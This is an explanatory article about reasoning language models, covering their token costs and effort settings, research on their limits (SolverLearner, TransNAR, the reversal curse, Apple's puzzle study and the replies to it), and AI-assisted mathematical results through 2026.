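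Reasoning models' extra computation is mostly wasted on easy questions. In May 2025, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many tokens with reasoning, and that a reasoning version of Microsoft's Phi-4 produced more than 50 "thoughts" in reply to "Hi". The Decoder found no consensus on when reasoning models were worth using, except for especially complex logic, science and programming tasks.

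Developers have since turned this choice into a setting. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini offered low, medium and high effort at prices 93 percent below o1's, as Bastian reported in The Decoder. According to The Batch's *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, most models at the start of that year reasoned step by step only when a user asked them to, but by the end of it most new ones did so routinely. Training for reasoning has become standard, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka expected in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*.

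Google's Gemini 4 models, released in autumn 2026, have three or four effort levels. Willison (2026) ran the Hydrogen version at its two highest levels. At "high" it used 5,311 output tokens and cost 3.99 cents, and at "xhigh" it used 31,477 tokens and cost about six times as much. Willison thought the results differed significantly. The longer run would have cost $1.89 at o1-preview's price, about eight times what he paid. Falling prices have made long chains of thought affordable for ordinary questions, but a long answer still costs much more than a short one.

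### The Riemann hypothesis

In a post quoted in *o1* (2024), Brown had written that o1 thought for seconds but that OpenAI wanted later versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks". He defended the cost by pointing to results that would be worth almost any price, such as a new cancer drug, better batteries or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

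The main obstacle to having a model reason for a week was that it might not do anything useful with the time, since o1-preview could still lose track of a game of tic-tac-toe. Price was a smaller obstacle. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 30 million in a week, which would have cost roughly $1,800 at o1-preview's rate.

In November 2026, 26 months after Brown's post, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. Brown was right that AI could become useful for such problems, and the aim The Decoder reported in 2024 was not hype. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to longer thinking, because the 2026 models also had better pre-training and much more reinforcement learning than o1.

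## What has he reported about the limits of machine reasoning?

Schreiner wrote two signed articles in 2024 about research on what language models can't do. In one, he reported that the models had trouble with arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system. The Decoder's other articles on the subject are either by Bastian or unsigned, like the one on Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*.

### Finding a rule and carrying it out

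Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and Amazon wanted to separate inductive reasoning, which derives a general rule from examples, from deductive reasoning, which applies a given rule to a particular case. Most tests mix the two. In their SolverLearner method, as Schreiner explained in The Decoder, a model sees a few inputs with their outputs and writes a function that maps the inputs to the outputs. An external program then runs the function on new inputs, so the model never has to apply its own rule. GPT-4 and similar models scored 100 percent in most cases.

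The models did worse when they had to apply a rule themselves, especially if it differed from what they had mostly seen in training. They could add in base ten but had difficulty in other bases. In base nine, for example, 27 + 62 is 100, but a model that adds as if in base ten answers 89. They had similar trouble with altered coordinate systems and sentences with unusual word order.

Schreiner concluded that the models were impressive at deriving rules but still struggled to apply them to new situations. Part of that gap comes from the test setup, because SolverLearner gives the model a computer that makes no arithmetic mistakes and the deductive tests don't. GPT-4's training data also probably included code for converting number systems, so the model may have recognised the rule without working it out.

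He passed on the important caveats that the researchers had not prompted the models to write a chain of thought and had not tested o1. But he also wrote, without naming a source, that such prompting could not raise deductive performance to a satisfactory level. That claim was too confident because o1, which relies on its chain of thought, had not yet been tested.

His other signed article, also in The Decoder, covers an attempt to fix the problem. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, often fail at exact calculations without external tools. Google DeepMind therefore connected a transformer to a second network already trained to execute algorithms on graphs, which represent a problem as points and links. In the combined system, TransNAR, the transformer processes a task as text, the second network processes it as a graph, and the transformer can use the second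 network's internal results. DeepMind tested TransNAR on 30 standard algorithms, such as sorting and binary search. It beat a plain transformer by more than 20 percentage points in several classes of algorithm, with especially clear gains on problems unlike those in training.

Schreiner explained TransNAR's design well but was generous about the result. He wrote that it could execute algorithms from a description in natural language, but it also needed each problem as a graph, which a plain transformer isn't given and a user wouldn't normally have. He reported the improvement but not the scores, so a reader can't tell whether TransNAR had become reliable or only less unreliable.

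### Facts that models can't combine or reverse

Schreiner ended the article on induction with a study from Ohio State University and Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder had covered it at greater length in an unsigned article, *Transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning*. The researchers asked whether a transformer can combine stored facts without writing out the steps. In a composition task, it has stored the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, and has to give the year Barack's wife was born. In a comparison task, it has to compare an attribute of two people, such as their ages.

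After 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training examples but could not handle new ones. The researchers kept training it for about 50 times as long, and it became almost perfect on new combinations of facts it had already practised combining. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. In the harder test, which used facts the model had learned only individually, it could compare the facts but not chain them together.

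The researchers traced the failure to where the network stores facts. For a comparison, the model looks up both facts in parallel. For a composition, its early layers find Michelle and its later layers then look up her birth year, so the later layers must store that fact too. They do so only if training has included combinations that use it. When the researchers made the layers share parameters, the model began to generalise in composition tasks as well, though slowly. Schreiner reported both the failure and the promising fix, but left out the caveat in the longer article that all the data were synthetic.

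The "reversal curse" is a simpler failure of the same kind. *The Reversal Curse*, by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". According to The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*, another article without a named author, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent. Models fine-tuned on facts about invented people in one direction got none of the reversed questions right. Making the model larger, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, did not help.

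Pre-training explains much of this. A sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother's name trains the model to predict her name from his, but not his from hers. The Decoder added that models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the curse concerns how they store knowledge more than whether they can draw the inference. It also noted that GPT-4's training to protect people's privacy may have lowered the 33 percent figure. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Meta later proposed to remedy the curse by training models on every text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact.

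### Reasoning or pattern matching

Other researchers changed easy questions slightly to see whether the models would still answer them correctly. Bastian reported on one such puzzle in The Decoder: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Most models rarely or never got it right, and GPT-4o, the best of them, was right about 60 percent of the time. The models also confidently defended their wrong answers.

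Apple's first study of this kind, from 2024, turned the school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Scores fell by 0.3 to 9.2 percent, depending on the model. Bastian's article in The Decoder quotes the researchers' conclusion that they found "no evidence of formal reasoning", though a fall of 0.3 percent is hardly evidence against it. In a more telling test, they added one relevant-sounding but useless statement to each problem, and every model did worse. In one case o1 adjusted prices for inflation although the question was about current prices. Bastian thought the dispute might be partly about vague terms such as "reasoning", and that it would matter less if future models could do their tasks reliably.

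In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues investigated whether the limit lies in training. As discussed above with DeepSeek-R1's training, they found that the original models overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts. They also read the models' chains of thought and found that the original models already used the successful strategies, and training only made them use those strategies more often. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. In The Decoder, Bastian linked the study to Sam Altman's suggestion that genuinely new scientific knowledge might require combining reasoning with a much bigger pre-trained model.

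In 2025, researchers at Arizona State University described chain-of-thought reasoning as a "brittle mirage". They trained a model from scratch to transform words, for example by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet or moving the last letter to the front. It failed when they changed the rule, the length of the word or even the format of the input. A model trained only on four-letter words added or dropped letters to make words of other lengths fit the pattern it had learned.

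The researchers controlled everything the model was trained on, but a model trained only on letter puzzles is a poor substitute for one trained on trillions of tokens. The unnamed writer of The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* did not raise this objection. The writer did try the researchers' example, in which a Gemini model contradicted itself about whether 1776 was a leap year, and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly.

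### Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*

Apple's researchers published their second study in June 2025, and an unsigned article, The Decoder's *Apple study finds "a fundamental scaling limitation" in reasoning models' thinking abilities*, covered it. The researchers chose four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
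- In Checkers Jumping, two rows of checkers on a line swap places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

They compared models with and without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, or Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning were more accurate and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better but used many more tokens. On hard puzzles, every model's accuracy dropped to zero.

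On easy puzzles, the reasoning models often found the answer early in their chains of thought, then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles they usually found it late, after many mistakes, and on hard puzzles they never found it. As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write shorter ones, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the steps of the solution method did not prevent the collapse.

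The Decoder reported the researchers' caveat that puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. It also said that all models broke down on difficult puzzles "regardless of available computing power", which was the finding most open to challenge.

### Room for the answer

The quickest reply came from Alex Lawsen of the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, who wrote it with Claude 4 Opus. According to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, in The Batch, Lawsen objected that Apple had ignored limits on output length, included unsolvable puzzles and judged the answers by unrealistic criteria. He later said he had meant the reply as satire of scientists who let language models write their papers, and that he hadn't checked Claude's work. He then corrected the reply's errors but kept its main criticism, which anyone can check with arithmetic.

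To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disk, and moves the n − 1 onto it. The number of moves is therefore one more than twice the number for n − 1 disks, or 2ⁿ − 1 in total. Apple asked for the complete list of moves and allowed about 64,000 tokens per answer. The table assumes ten tokens per move. Its last column shows how often a model would finish without a mistake if it got 99.9 percent of moves right.

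| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

With fifteen disks, the answer alone would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. On this assumption, no model could have given a full answer for thirteen or more disks, however well it reasoned. A model that works through every move in its chain of thought and then repeats the list would exceed the limit at twelve disks.

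The last column shows a separate problem with Apple's interpretation. Small errors add up over many steps, as in the earlier twenty-step example, and each added disk roughly doubles the number of steps. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly without a sudden decline in the model's ability to reason.

Apple's ban on tools matters for the same reason. A program that prints every Tower of Hanoi move for any number of disks takes only a few lines, and critics mentioned by The Decoder pointed out that models can sometimes solve such problems by writing code. In the study Schreiner covered in 2024, models had already done far better when they wrote the procedure and a computer carried it out. His account of that study describes Apple's results on the puzzle better than the phrase "fundamental scaling limitation" does.

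But the output limit doesn't explain all the failures. In Apple's test with ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake after about 100 moves, with most of its tokens unused. The models also failed at the checkers puzzle, where swapping n checkers with n others takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Even with 20 on each side, the answer needs only 440 moves, or about 4,400 tokens.

In River Crossing, six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat for three, so Apple was wrong to count those cases as failures. But Claude also failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. A Spanish team repeated part of the study using only solvable versions. According to The Decoder, the models struggled most with moderate sizes, such as five pairs, which have few solutions, and often did better on much larger puzzles with many solutions. The team also found that models had trouble with about eight disks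 in Tower of Hanoi, even when they could solve the puzzle in stages. It rejected Apple's claim that reasoning models are fundamentally incapable of general reasoning, and described them as searchers tuned by reinforcement learning that work partly by chance.

Apple's comparison on easy puzzles also still holds, since length was no obstacle there. Its finding that models didn't benefit from being given a method holds too, at least for puzzles whose answers fit within the output limit. The shorter chains of thought on hard puzzles are harder to interpret. A model might reasonably stop early because it can't list 32,767 moves, but that wouldn't explain stopping early on a puzzle that needs only a few hundred tokens.

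### Chollet's claim about mathematics

In The Decoder's November 2024 article on Orion, François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued more broadly that deep learning and language models could not solve mathematical problems by themselves. He said they needed discrete search, a separate procedure that systematically tries different solution paths and checks them. He cited AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for formal proofs, and called the Gemini language model's role in it "basically cosmetic". A month earlier, he had said in Bastian's Decoder article on Apple that the inability of language models to do logic was becoming "self-evident conventional wisdom".

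A result from OpenAI soon challenged the claim. In July 2025, the company announced that an experimental language model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language without tools or internet access. Chollet's position is compatible with this result only if a long chain of thought counts as search. It arguably does, since reasoning models try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. But that search takes place inside the language model, and Chollet had argued that it had to come from outside.

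On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero or the whole space, into itself. The answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that an internal Claude model found a counterexample, which Anthropic presented in a five-page paper. The company's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

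It is unclear which tools the model had while looking for the counterexample. If it worked only in its chain of thought, the result refutes Chollet's claim for research mathematics as well as for competitions. If it tested many candidates with a proof checker, Chollet could call that discrete search, although the language model would still have had to come up with the idea. Checking a finished proof by computer doesn't support his claim, because it only verifies an argument that has already been found.

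### Unfamiliar tasks in 2026

Researchers were still finding failures on simple questions in 2026. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, a journal paper published that year, tested leading models on natural variations of simple problems, much like the Alice puzzle. Most generalised poorly, including reasoning models from DeepSeek. Because the problems are short, neither an output limit nor small errors accumulating over thousands of steps can explain the failures. The paper is weaker evidence about the newest systems, because models change in the time a journal takes to publish.

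The evidence for improvement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts models into unfamiliar, game-like environments where they have to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to results Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent.

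Schreiner wrote in March that companies quickly target new benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from training on similar games. But a model that could only repeat familiar patterns should not get this far in environments whose rules it has to discover. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so its shortfall of nearly 30 points depended on the software around the model.
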